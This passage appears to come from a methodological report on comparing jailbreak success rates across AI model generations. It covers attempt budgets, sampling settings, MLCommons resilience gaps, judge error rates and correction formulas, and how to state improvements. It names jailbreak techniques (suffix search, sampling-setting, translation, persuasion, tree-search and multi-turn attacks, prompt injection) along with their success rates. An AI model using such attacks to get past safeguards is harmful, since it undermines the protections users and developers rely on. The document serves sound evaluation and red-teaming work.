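Chouldechova and colleagues' main case study compares two attacks, but testers can make the same mistake when comparing two models. In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced an attack that varies the model's sampling settings and leaves the request unchanged. They reported an ASR of 89% against a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, compared with 31% for an established attack that searches for a suffix to add to the request.

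For the suffix attack, Huang and colleagues ran 500 search steps and generated one response per goal. For their own attack, they used 49 combinations of settings and drew eight responses from each, or 392 responses per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising of these for the judge.

If each attempt at a goal has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts will produce at least one success 98% of the time. The 89% is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while the 31% is a one-shot rate, so the gap between them does not show which attack is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give the suffix attack 392 attempts, using suffixes from different steps of its search.

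One study of two Llama 2 models tested how much sampling settings affect jailbreak success. It drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings. The average chance that a single response succeeded stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the chance that at least one of 49 succeeded rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, the probability of success fell for many requests, but for others it rose from practically zero to a small value, and small probabilities add up over 49 attempts. A team that tests two generations at different temperatures may therefore see a difference caused by the settings rather than the models. A pilot with one attempt per request might not reveal the problem.

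Testers also need to allow the same number of attempts with and without a jailbreak when they measure how much it adds to plain requests. Chu and colleagues evaluated 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 attempts but sending the plain requests only once. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature and reached 83%. They used a different judge, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but repeating the plain requests could match most of the 57 points that the jailbreak appeared to add.

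### Why MLCommons' average gap fell

The MLCommons benchmark shows how a team can match conditions carefully within one test and still be unable to compare the result with its own previous test. Its main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = safe-response rate on plain requests − safe-response rate under attack

A negative gap means that the model gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one.

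For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 public prompts on twelve models. They kept prompts that drew an unsafe response from at least two models, and from these chose the 75 in each category that most models handled safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 per category, favouring short, direct requests that would be easy to transform.

Maple and colleagues chose models by number of downloads from the open-weight models available through the hosting company Together AI, with at most one per vendor in each size class. Eight models completed the tests, three with up to 31 billion parameters and five with more. They used twelve single-turn attacks but reported results for eleven, because the evaluator could not handle the other one properly.

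Within version 1.0, the gap is a matched comparison of plain and attacked requests, because both ran with the same settings and evaluator. The rates are shares of responses, so sending more attacked prompts than plain ones does not by itself inflate the gap. It would if Maple and colleagues had counted a goal as lost whenever any of the attacks worked.

Between the two versions, almost everything changed:

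| | Version 0.5 (2025) | Version 1.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, text models | 19.81 points | 7.57 points |
| Models | 39, anonymous | 8, named |
| Goals | 1,200 in twelve categories | 264 in eleven categories |
| Attacks | Included role-play, translation and multi-turn set-ups | Eleven single-turn attacks reported |
| Judge | Evaluator adapted from the safety benchmark | New evaluator, revised scoring standard |

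The figures for version 0.5 come from MLCommons' description of the method and its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, which also reports that 35 of the 39 models received a lower grade under attack. Because of these differences, Maple and colleagues do not treat the fall as direct evidence of safer models.

The change in which models were tested could alone account for most of the fall. The three smaller models in version 1.0 averaged about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged about −0.5, which means the attacks made almost no difference to them on average. With seven small models and one large one at the same averages, the overall gap would have been about 18 points. A shift from mostly small to mostly large models could therefore reduce the average by more than ten points even if no model had improved.

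Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) reports the version 0.5 results anonymously, as MLCommons' policy for unfinished benchmarks requires, so readers cannot look for a model that appears in both versions. MLCommons could investigate by running version 1.0 on the earlier panel. All of those models had open weights, so it would only need copies of them.

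### What to fix and record

Testers have to match the models' settings as well as the attempt budget, because settings can matter more than the change of generation. Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, reports that the ASR of Grok 4.1 Fast in multi-turn attacks, which unfold over a conversation, was 44.83 percentage points lower with reasoning mode on. If a new generation has reasoning on by default and the old one did not, testing both with their default settings is a fair way to compare the two products. But a paper that credits better safety training for the difference needs results with the same reasoning setting for both.

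Multi-turn results also cannot be compared with single-turn ones. Cisco found that GPT-5.4's attack success rate (ASR) was 2.74% in single-turn attacks and 24.68% in multi-turn attacks. Gemini 3 Pro's ASR rose from 18.10% to 73.35%, while the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite was almost 35 percentage points lower in multi-turn attacks.

The table lists what testers should keep the same and what they should record so that others can check.

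| Condition | Keep the same | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The same requests in the same proportions | Text or identifier of each request, and its source |
| Attacks | The same methods, with equal opportunity to adapt to each model | Code version, attack settings, every prompt |
| Attacker model | The same model and instructions | Exact version, and whether it also scores responses |
| Attempt budget | The same limit and stopping rule | Attempts used on each goal, failed calls, calls to other models |
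| Temperature and other sampling settings | The same values, including reasoning mode | All values and random seeds |
| System prompt | The same text, or none for both | Full text |
| Filters | On for both or off for both | Which filters ran, and any missing replies |
| Model snapshot | One fixed version of each model throughout | Dated version or checkpoint, numerical precision |
| Date | Both models in the same period | Time of every call |

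An equal number of attempts does not guarantee equal effort. Nguyen and colleagues point out that some attacks also call other models to write or score prompts, so testers should count those calls separately.

A model's name is not enough to identify the snapshot. Maple and colleagues meant to exclude every model they had used to create the attacks from their panel. They had generated one attack with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but a compressed copy of the same checkpoint, which Together AI served under a slightly different name, ended up on the panel. They noticed only after running the tests. They warn that the gap measured for this copy may be too large, and they plan to match models by checkpoint in future.

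Goel and colleagues ask for a log of every prompt and response, with the time, model version and attack configuration. Later researchers can use such a log to correct some mismatches between studies. If one team made 100 attempts per goal and another made ten, an analyst can count only the first ten attempts per goal from the larger study. Chouldechova and colleagues write that correcting a mismatch afterwards is often infeasible without very detailed records, and they had to run new experiments for their own case study. The log can be kept private. Maple and colleagues withhold their attack prompts from the public but give authorised auditors access.

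### When nobody can repeat the old test

The cleanest design is to attack both generations side by side, in the same week. This is often impossible because outsiders can't test a hosted model after its provider retires it. Hosts can also drop open-weight models. Maple and colleagues lost two of the ten models they had selected for version 1.0 when Together AI changed its catalogue.

If the old model is no longer available, testers can still run the old protocol on the new one, with the original goals, attacker model and budget. If the earlier team saved its responses, a single judge can score both sets. But the developer may have trained the new model on those goals. Chouldechova and colleagues give this as an example of why repeating a procedure is not enough for a valid comparison.

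A difference in capability can cause a similar problem. Maple and colleagues note that a weak model may reply harmlessly to an encoded request because it fails to understand it. A more capable successor may decode the request, leaving only its safety training or a filter to prevent a harmful reply. The newer model could therefore look less robust to that attack even if its safety training is better.

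Replaying saved prompts is also unfair if an adaptive attack developed them on the old model. In Mitra's Gemma study, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by only about half from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 when each model faced attacks that had evolved on it. Comparing Gemma 3's ASR on its own evolved attacks (68.7%) with Gemma 4's ASR on attacks from earlier generations (14–18%) would give a fall of 74% to 80%.

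An obsolete attacker model creates a different dilemma. If testers keep using it, the comparison is matched, but the results may say little about the attacks that the new model will face. If they use a stronger attacker only on the new model, they cannot separate the change in the attacker from the change in the model. The best solution is to run both attackers on both models. If the old model has been retired, testers can still fill three of the four cells, as in this invented example:

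| ASR by goal | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacker | 10% | 5% |
| New attacker | Not available | 12% |

Against the old attacker, the ASR fell from 10% to 5%, which is evidence that the model improved. The increase from 5% to 12% on the new model shows how much stronger the new attacker is. Comparing 10% with 12% shows how exposed each model was to the attacker of its own time, and that exposure rose slightly. Franco's comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 includes only the equivalents of the 10% and 12% figures.

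Chouldechova and colleagues also argue that identical procedures are not always necessary. To compare toxic speech in English and French, for example, testers need different prompts but can apply one definition. By the same reasoning, a threat model could specify "the best publicly known attack that costs up to $100 per goal". Testers would then use different attacks each year to estimate the same kind of quantity, and comparing 10% with 12% would be coherent. But they would have to show that they had found the best attack each time, which is difficult, and they still could not tell from the result how much of the change was due to the model.

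Another partial remedy is to include one unchanged model in every round of testing as an anchor. An open-weight model is suitable because testers can keep their own copy. If the anchor's ASR rises from 20% to 30% between two rounds, and the rise is too large to be chance, the test must have become harsher. Suppose the old commercial model scored 12% in the earlier round and its successor scored 15% in the later one. Subtracting the anchor's ten-point rise reduces the successor's figure to 5%, while scaling it by 20/30 reduces it to 10%.

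Both corrections suggest an improvement, but of different sizes. Both also assume that the harsher test affected the anchor and the successor in the same way. The MLCommons results give reason to doubt this, since the same attacks affected small models far more than large ones. Testers can check the assumption by using several anchors that differ in size and developer. If the anchors' rates change by very different amounts, no single correction will make the two rounds comparable.

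## How much of a measured improvement can come from the judge?

The judge can account for all of a measured improvement. Two generations of a model may face the same goals, attacks and attempt budget and still get different ASRs because the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's. Using the same judge for both models does not rule this out, because its error rates may differ between them. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco argues that the panel of five judge models does not change the gaps between the three Anthropic models because the same panel judges each one. This argument requires the panel to make mistakes at the same rates on all three.

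### The two error rates

A judge can miss real successes or count failed attacks as successes. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. A success is real if it meets the standard the testers care about, which in practice is the verdict of careful human reviewers.

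Suppose testers make one attempt per goal, and a fraction a of the attempts really succeed. The judge counts TPR × a of these. The remaining fraction, 1 − a, fails, and the judge wrongly counts FPR × (1 − a). Adding the two gives:

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally robust models can have different measured attack success rates. In the invented example below, attacks actually succeed on 10% of goals in both generations, and the judge detects 90% of those successes. The only difference is that the judge more often mistakes the older model's harmless answers for successful attacks.

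| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes in 1,000 goals | 100 | 100 |
| Real successes counted (TPR 90%) | 90 | 90 |
| Failed attacks counted as successes | 90 (FPR 10%) | 18 (FPR 2%) |
| Measured ASR | 18.0% | 10.8% |

The measured rate falls by 40%, although nothing about the model's robustness has changed.

Half of the older model's 180 counted successes are false alarms, even though the judge is wrong about only one failed attack in ten. Failed attacks outnumber real successes nine to one, so even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms. False alarms outnumber correctly counted successes whenever the true success rate is below FPR / (TPR + FPR), which is 10% for this judge on the older model. At a true success rate of 2%, the judge would count 18 real successes and 98 false ones. False alarms therefore matter most for the best current models, which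 have low ASRs.

Judge errors can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. If the judge's error rates are the same on both models, the measured difference is the real difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a real drop in ASR from 4% to 2% is measured as a drop from 13.2% to 11.6%. The true ASR has halved, but the measured relative reduction is only 12%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the bias in the measured rate reverses at high true rates, where missed successes outnumber false alarms. The same judge would measure a true rate of 80% as 74%.

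A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still produce different ASRs for them when their true success rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks really succeed half the time on two systems and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, but the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. Most of the judge's errors are missed successes on the first system and false alarms on the second, a difference that a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

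### Published comparisons that changed with the judge

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) re-examines a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. According to the automated judge, attacks succeeded on about 12.5% of requests against o1 and 21.1% against Claude. If the two models were equally robust, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. According to human reviewers, the rates were 8% and 10%, a gap that would arise by chance 38% of the time. The judge overstated Claude's rate by 11.1 percentage points but o1's by only 4.5.

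Beyer and colleagues estimated the automated figures from a chart, so those figures are approximate. They accept the original paper's overall conclusion because OpenAI supported it with larger internal tests. The two models come from different companies, but this doesn't affect the calculation.

Franco's study contains a similar case between two models from one company. Scoring models chose which attempts the panel would review. The numbers of confirmed successes and the panel's confirmation rates imply that the scoring models flagged about 15.7% of tree-search attempts against Opus 4.8 and 9.3% against Fable 5.1. By those rates alone, the newer model would have looked about 40% more robust, but after the panel's review the two were almost level. The scorer changed between the rounds, which probably explains most of the difference.

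The scorer's reliability also depended on the attack. Against Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed more than half of the tree-search attempts that the scorer flagged, but only 15.5% of those from iterative refinement. This may be because iterative refinement could send up to 96 prompts per goal, and each answer was another chance for a false alarm.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its mistakes are independent, it will record at least one false success on 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts each, even if no attack works. Giving both generations the same attempt budget doesn't cancel this effect. With the error rates from the first example and ten attempts per goal, two models that nobody can jailbreak would get ASRs by goal of 65% and 18%. A judge that misreads one answer will often misread similar ones, so real mistakes are rarely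 independent and the true inflation is probably smaller. Testers who have checked a judge on single answers still need to check it on the complete procedure, including the step that picks the best of many answers.

### The same attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much the choice of judge matters. They ran eight attacks with 50 goals on three open models, Llama 2 (7B), Vicuna (7B) and Qwen3 (8B), and scored the results with three judges. The first, keyword matching, counted an answer as a success if it contained none of the listed refusal phrases. The second was a classifier that other researchers had trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. The third was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that followed StrongREJECT's scoring instructions, and any score above 0.5 counted as a success.

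The first three columns of figures show ASR by goal for three of the attacks, averaged over the models. The last two show ASR for a single model, averaged over all eight attacks.

| Judge | Translation | Fictional scenario | Persuasion | Vicuna, all attacks | Qwen3, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 96.0% | 66.0% | 62.0% | 86.8% | 73.5% |
| Trained classifier | 62.7% | 0% | 6.7% | 27.5% | 17.8% |
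| Rubric-based judge | 2.7% | 37.3% | 52.7% | 47.3% | 23.3% |

The translation attack, which puts the request into a language with little training data, succeeded in 144 of 150 cases under keyword matching and in 4 of 150 under the rubric. It ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under the rubric. No judge was consistently the strictest. The classifier gave much higher success rates than the rubric for translation but recorded no successes for the fictional scenario.

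All three judges produced the same ranking, with Llama 2 the most robust and Vicuna the least, but the size of the differences depended on the judge. A paper might compare Vicuna, from 2023, with Qwen3, from 2025, as an older and a newer model. Qwen3's average ASR is 15% lower than Vicuna's under keyword matching, 35% lower under the classifier and 51% lower under the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues ran the two models with different sampling settings, so none of these figures isolates progress between the models, but switching the judge from keyword matching to the rubric is enough to more than triple the apparent improvement.

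Nguyen and colleagues warn that disagreement between judges does not show which one is mistaken, so it is not enough to conclude that the rubric-based judge is right and the others are wrong. Two judges may apply the same definition of success and make different errors, or they may apply different definitions correctly. Keyword matching measures fairly well whether a model avoided the listed refusal phrases, but the result is misleading when a paper presents it as the rate of harmful help.

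There is some independent evidence for the translation attack. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna answers that went to the classifier and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so it must have counted at least 21 of these harmless translations. This fits what Souly and colleagues found when they re-ran an earlier translation attack.

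We have less reason to trust the rubric-based judge on the persuasion attack. The model that scored the answers also wrote the persuasive prompts, and it scored the attack as successful on all 50 goals against Vicuna. Nobody had validated it for this task, and its instructions are to give the higher score when in doubt. The three procedures also chose among multiple answers in different ways, which may explain some of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance.

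Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on a much larger scale: 5.27 million answers from 25 models under ten attacks. StrongREJECT's judge consistently gave lower ASRs than HarmBench's, as its stricter definition would suggest. The gap varied by up to 24% across models and 25% for particular attacks, so it can distort comparisons between models in a way that a constant gap mostly would not. It varied even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B model, so readers can't assume that a judge makes the same errors on two generations with a common ancestor. Beyer and colleagues had no human labels for this test, so they could not tell how much of the variation came from each judge.

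### Why a new generation can be harder to judge

Testers usually choose or train a judge using answers from existing models. If a new model answers in a different style, the judge's error rates measured on its predecessor may no longer apply.

Judges can misjudge the answers that Maple and colleagues describe, which open with a refusal or a safety warning, offer an apparently safer alternative, and still include material that advances the harmful goal. Keyword matching counts such an answer as a failed attack if it contains a refusal phrase. A model-based judge may make the same mistake if it gives the opening too much weight or receives only the beginning of the text. Franco notes that automated judges also tend toward the opposite error, rewarding answers that begin compliantly even when the rest is harmless.

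If a new generation gives more of these mixed answers, the judge's TPR falls. Suppose the true rate is 10% for both generations and the FPR is 2%, but the TPR drops from 90% to 50% because the new model adds warnings to its harmful answers. The measured ASR falls from 10.8% to 6.8%, an apparent improvement of 37%. This error is hard to notice because the missed answers look like refusals, which testers seldom reread.

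Maple and colleagues tried to solve this by scoring each answer from 0 to 2 on two separate scales. Legitimization measures whether the answer treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and enablement measures whether it gives usable help. For most categories of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe. An answer that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it scores 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement, so it counts as unsafe.

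Length and tone can affect judges too. Chouldechova and colleagues cite HarmBench's finding that ASRs fall as the target model's answers get longer, and suggest that judges' error rates may vary with length. In a side experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had three small models rate the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10. Rewriting the answers in a fearful tone, with the information meant to stay the same, lowered the average rating by 0.44 to 1.95 points. Padding the answers raised two of the models' ratings by about 0.2 points and lowered the third's by 0.28. The models rated quality, not harm, so these figures are not error rates for jailbreak judges, but they suggest that changing an answer's style could change a judge's verdict.

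New safety measures can also make a model look less robust than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues report that a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, but rarely made this error on other models. A successor without this response style would have a lower ASR even if it were no more robust. Beyer and colleagues cite a similar result for models with "circuit breakers", a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. Judges produced more false positives on these models than on the undefended versions, which would hide part of the defence's benefit.

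### Correcting the measured rate

If testers know both error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

corrected ASR = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the first example, this gives (18 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 10% for the older model and (10.8 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 10% for the newer one, so the false improvement disappears. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the method to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

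To make the correction, testers need a sample of human-labelled answers from which to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR. The judge must also do better than guessing, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes as TPR > FPR. These rates must also hold for the answers in the full test. The labelled sample can contain a larger share of successes than the full test, because testers calculate the TPR from successes alone and the FPR from failures alone. But its successes and failures must be no easier or harder to judge than those in the full test.

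A comparison between generations may not meet this last condition if testers label answers from only one model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of error rates across models assumes the judge behaves the same on each. If testers pool the labels in the first example and use the average FPR of 6% for both models, the corrected rates become 14.3% and 5.7%. This shared correction increases the false improvement from 40% to 60%.

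Correcting the rate also adds uncertainty, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate, a:

variance = [ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here n is the number of answers in the test, m₀ is the number of labelled failures, and m₁ is the number of labelled successes. Multiplying the square root of the variance by 1.96 gives the margin of a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The table below applies the formula to the first example, with 1,000 answers, 100 labelled failures and 100 labelled successes for each model. It leaves out the small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues add.

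| | Older model | Newer model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured ASR | 18.0% ± 2.4 | 10.8% ± 1.9 | 7.2 ± 3.1 points |
| Corrected ASR | 10.0% ± 7.3 | 10.0% ± 3.6 | 0 ± 8.1 points |

The uncorrected difference is an error, although it looks well established. Correcting it gives the right difference, but with too much uncertainty to rule out a real change of several points in either direction.

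Even an unlimited number of test answers would shrink the margin for the older model only from 7.3 to 6.7 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 labelled failures. Labelling 400 failures instead of 100 would reduce the margin to 4.5 points. When the true rate is low, it is therefore better to label more failures than successes. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first to see which kind of error is more common, then dividing the remaining labels accordingly.

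The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so it magnifies sampling error more when the judge is weaker. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%, the denominator is 0.2, and the correction multiplies every sampling error by five. A better judge or a smaller test that people score by hand is then likely to be more useful than a correction.

### The errors that MLCommons measured

Maple and colleagues published their judge's error rates, which is unusual. The judge for version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark missed 16.4% of unsafe answers (a TPR of 83.6%) and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as unsafe. They had tuned it to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, which tends to produce more false alarms. They describe both rates as worse than their target.

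These error rates cannot be used to correct the benchmark's results. The measured unsafe rate under attack was 18.65%, so the correction would give (18.65 − 37.9) / (83.6 − 37.9), or about −42%. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers should flag about 38% of answers even from a perfectly safe model. At least one of the error rates must therefore have differed on the benchmark's own answers, and false alarms were probably much rarer there. The labelled answers may have been harder to judge than the benchmark's average answer.

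The labelled set was also narrow. It contained 859 answers to 15 requests, from 12 models under ten attacks, and did not include two attacks that Maple and colleagues added later. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers, and one person labelled the rest. The nine agreed well on whether each answer was unsafe, with a reliability of 0.88 (1 is perfect), but less well on the two underlying scores, with 0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement.

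Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe rates as precise, but consider the judge stable enough for relative grades, which divide each model's unsafe rate by that of a fixed reference model. They acknowledge that the judge's errors may not cancel, since they may vary between models and attacks. But division doesn't remove false alarms even when the error rates are identical. In the earlier example, the true rates of 4% and 2% have a ratio of 2, while the measured rates of 13.2% and 11.6% have a ratio of only 1.14.

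This problem affects the resilience gap less because the gap is the difference between two rates, so a constant number of false alarms cancels out. But this requires the judge to have the same error rates on answers to plain and attacked requests, and Maple and colleagues report that answers to attacked requests are harder for both people and models to judge.

### What to report about the judge

The most useful addition to a paper is a human-labelled sample of answers from each generation, with the judge's TPR and FPR on each. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for judge performance by model and by attack, and Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples by hand for any new model, attack or defence. A hundred random answers would probably be enough to detect a difference in FPR as large as 10% against 2%, but they give a much less precise estimate of how many successes the judge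 misses. If the true success rate were 10%, the sample would contain about ten successes, and if the judge caught nine of them, the 95% interval for its TPR would run from 56% to almost 100%.

Testers can get a more precise estimate from the same amount of labeling by sampling flagged and unflagged answers separately. In the first example, the judge flagged 180 of the older model's answers and passed 820. Suppose reviewers label 60 of the flagged answers and find 30 real successes, then label 250 of the passed answers and find three. The estimated number of real successes is 180 × 30/60 + 820 × 3/250, or about 100, which is the correct total. Reviewers who read only flagged answers, as Franco's panel did, can remove false alarms but cannot find successes the judge missed.

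The reviewers should not know which model generation wrote an answer, in case they expect the newer one to be safer. Nguyen and colleagues also ask papers to state who labelled the answers, what instructions they followed and how they settled disagreements. At least two people should label some of the same answers, because a judge's measured error includes any mistakes in the labels.

Percentage agreement is a poor summary when successes are rare. If 10% of attacks succeed, a judge that never reports a success still agrees with the human labels 90% of the time. Kappa makes this problem visible because it corrects for chance agreement. In Mitra's Gemma study, it was only 0.15.

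A paper should also show the comparison at several thresholds, such as StrongREJECT scores above 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, or different numbers of votes on a panel. In Franco's study, the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 changed with the number of votes required. Beyer and colleagues recommend using several judges for the same reason. If the newer model does better under every judge and threshold, the improvement is unlikely to be due to the strictness of any one judge. All the judges could still miss the same well-disguised answers, and only people who read a sample of the apparent refusals would find them.

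## How should the size of an improvement be stated?

Even when two ASRs are comparable and the judge is reliable, there are several correct ways to state the difference between the two rates. The choice of measure can make the same improvement look large or small.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on the same goals and attacks, which makes its figures a convenient example. Across tree search and persuasion, 902 of 15,652 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 426 of 15,652 against Fable 5, so the ASR by attempt fell from 5.76% to 2.72%.

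### Four measures of one change

In this table, p₁ is the older model's ASR and p₂ is the newer model's.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | p₁ − p₂ | 5.76% − 2.72% = 3.04 percentage points |
| Relative reduction | (p₁ − p₂) / p₁ | 3.04 / 5.76 = 53% |
| Risk ratio | p₂ / p₁ | 2.72 / 5.76 = 0.47 |
| Odds ratio | [p₂ / (1 − p₂)] / [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] | (426 / 15,226) / (902 / 14,750) = 0.46 |

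The absolute difference is about 30 fewer successes per 1,000 attempts. The relative reduction is the share of the older model's successes that disappeared. The risk ratio, a term from medicine, is the newer model's rate as a fraction of the older one's, so it equals one minus the relative reduction. The odds ratio compares the two models' odds, which are successes divided by failures.

Writers need to distinguish percentages from percentage points. "ASR fell by 3%" could mean that the rate fell by about 3 percentage points, from 5.76% to 2.72%, or that it fell by 3% of its original value, from 5.76% to 5.59%.

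A paper could report this result as "53% fewer jailbreaks" or as "resistance rose from 94% to 97%". Both describe the same drop from 902 successes to 426. The first leaves out that jailbreaks were already uncommon, and the second makes it hard to notice that they fell by more than half. A relative change also depends on which outcome the paper counts. Successes fell by 53%, but resisted attempts rose by only 3%.

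The odds ratio doesn't have this problem, because counting resisted attempts instead of successes just inverts it, from 0.46 to 2.19. Readers will mostly meet it in papers that use logistic regression, a common statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. They should not read it as a risk ratio, because the two are close when both rates are low but differ more as the rates rise. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a relative reduction of 79%. The odds ratio is 0.13, so a paper that misread it as a risk ratio would wrongly report a reduction of 87%.

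Relative changes over several releases should be combined by multiplying the risk ratios, not by adding the percentages. Successes rose 201%, from 426 against Fable 5 to 1,282 against Fable 5.1 (with a newer attacker). Adding this to the earlier 53% fall would give a net rise of 148%, but the actual rise from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 is 42% (0.472 × 3.009 = 1.42). Absolute differences can be added, and here they give −3.04 + 5.47 = 2.43 percentage points.

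A paper should give each model's raw rate with its counts, then the absolute and relative change. For example, it could say, "The two attacks succeeded in 902 of 15,652 attempts against Opus 4.8 (5.76%) and 426 of 15,652 against Fable 5 (2.72%), a fall of 3.04 percentage points, or 53%." Readers can calculate other measures from the counts.

### Large percentages from small rates

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI estimated how often Sol, the largest model in that family, would break the company's content rules in ordinary use by having it write new final replies to past ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that disallowed sexual content "increased by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%". That is about 20 more violations per 100,000 replies, though a 40% increase sounds serious. These violations were not jailbreaks, but the same arithmetic applies to a very low ASR.

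Rounding makes such percentages hard to check. The card also reports that disallowed responses about mental health fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%, although those two rates imply a 33% fall. Before rounding, the first rate could have been anywhere from 0.025% to 0.035% and the second anywhere from 0.015% to 0.025%, so the published rates fit any reduction from zero to 57%.

Relative reductions can also make a smaller improvement look like the main one. Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the ASR fell by 79% for static transformations and by 41% for tree search. But the static attacks had hardly ever worked, so the 79% reduction represents 63 fewer successes in 46,956 attempts. The 41% reduction for tree search represents 274 fewer in 7,826.

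Relative changes near zero still matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The gain is only 3.56 points, but successful attacks became about 18 times rarer, which matters a great deal to a company whose model faces millions of attacks. The factor of 18 is credible only if the judge's false alarms are rarer than the 0.21% of attacks that still succeeded.

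A ratio can be almost impossible to interpret without the raw rates. OpenAI writes that the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. A tenfold increase could mean that the share blocked rose from 5% to 50%, which would reduce the share getting through from 95% to 50%. It could also mean a rise from 9.9% to 99%, which would reduce the share getting through from 90.1% to 1%.

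### Categories that got worse

The 53% reduction from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is an average over ten categories of harm, and the change varied widely between categories. The table shows five of the ten.

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 9.24% | 0.28% | −8.97 | −97% |
| Criminal and economic | 8.21% | 1.72% | −6.49 | −79% |
| Child safety | 10.78% | 5.15% | −5.62 | −52% |
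| Decision and cognitive | 3.77% | 3.26% | −0.50 | −13% |
| Information and political | 3.46% | 3.84% | +0.37 | +11% |
| All ten categories | 5.76% | 2.72% | −3.04 | −53% |

Cybersecurity and crime make up 22% of the goals but account for 55% of the fall in successful attacks. Franco writes that Fable 5 leads the other two models in every category except child safety, but the study's counts show that information and political goals are also an exception, with 41 successful attacks against Fable 5 and 37 against Opus 4.8.

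Four extra successes could easily be chance. Under tree search alone, however, successes rose from 29 to 39 in that category, from 80 to 94 in the decision and cognitive category (which includes medical and financial advice), and from 79 to 81 on ethical and social goals. Persuasion became less effective in all ten categories, so pooling the two attacks hides most of these increases.

An average can also stay level while one category gets much worse. OpenAI tested its models on difficult requests drawn from real use, without an added attack. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the simple average of the safe-response rates in eight categories fell only from 93.1% to 93.0%, but the unsafe-response rate for gore rose from 20.0% to 29.2%. OpenAI published the rate for each category and named gore as the exception in its text. Authors who report an average improvement should do the same, preferably with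 counts, because the rate in a category with few goals can change a lot by chance.

### Refusal as a rival explanation

A model that answers less often will score better on a jailbreak test, even if it is just as easy to break when it does answer. Testers can separate the two effects by splitting the ASR:

ASR = reply rate × ASR among answered attempts

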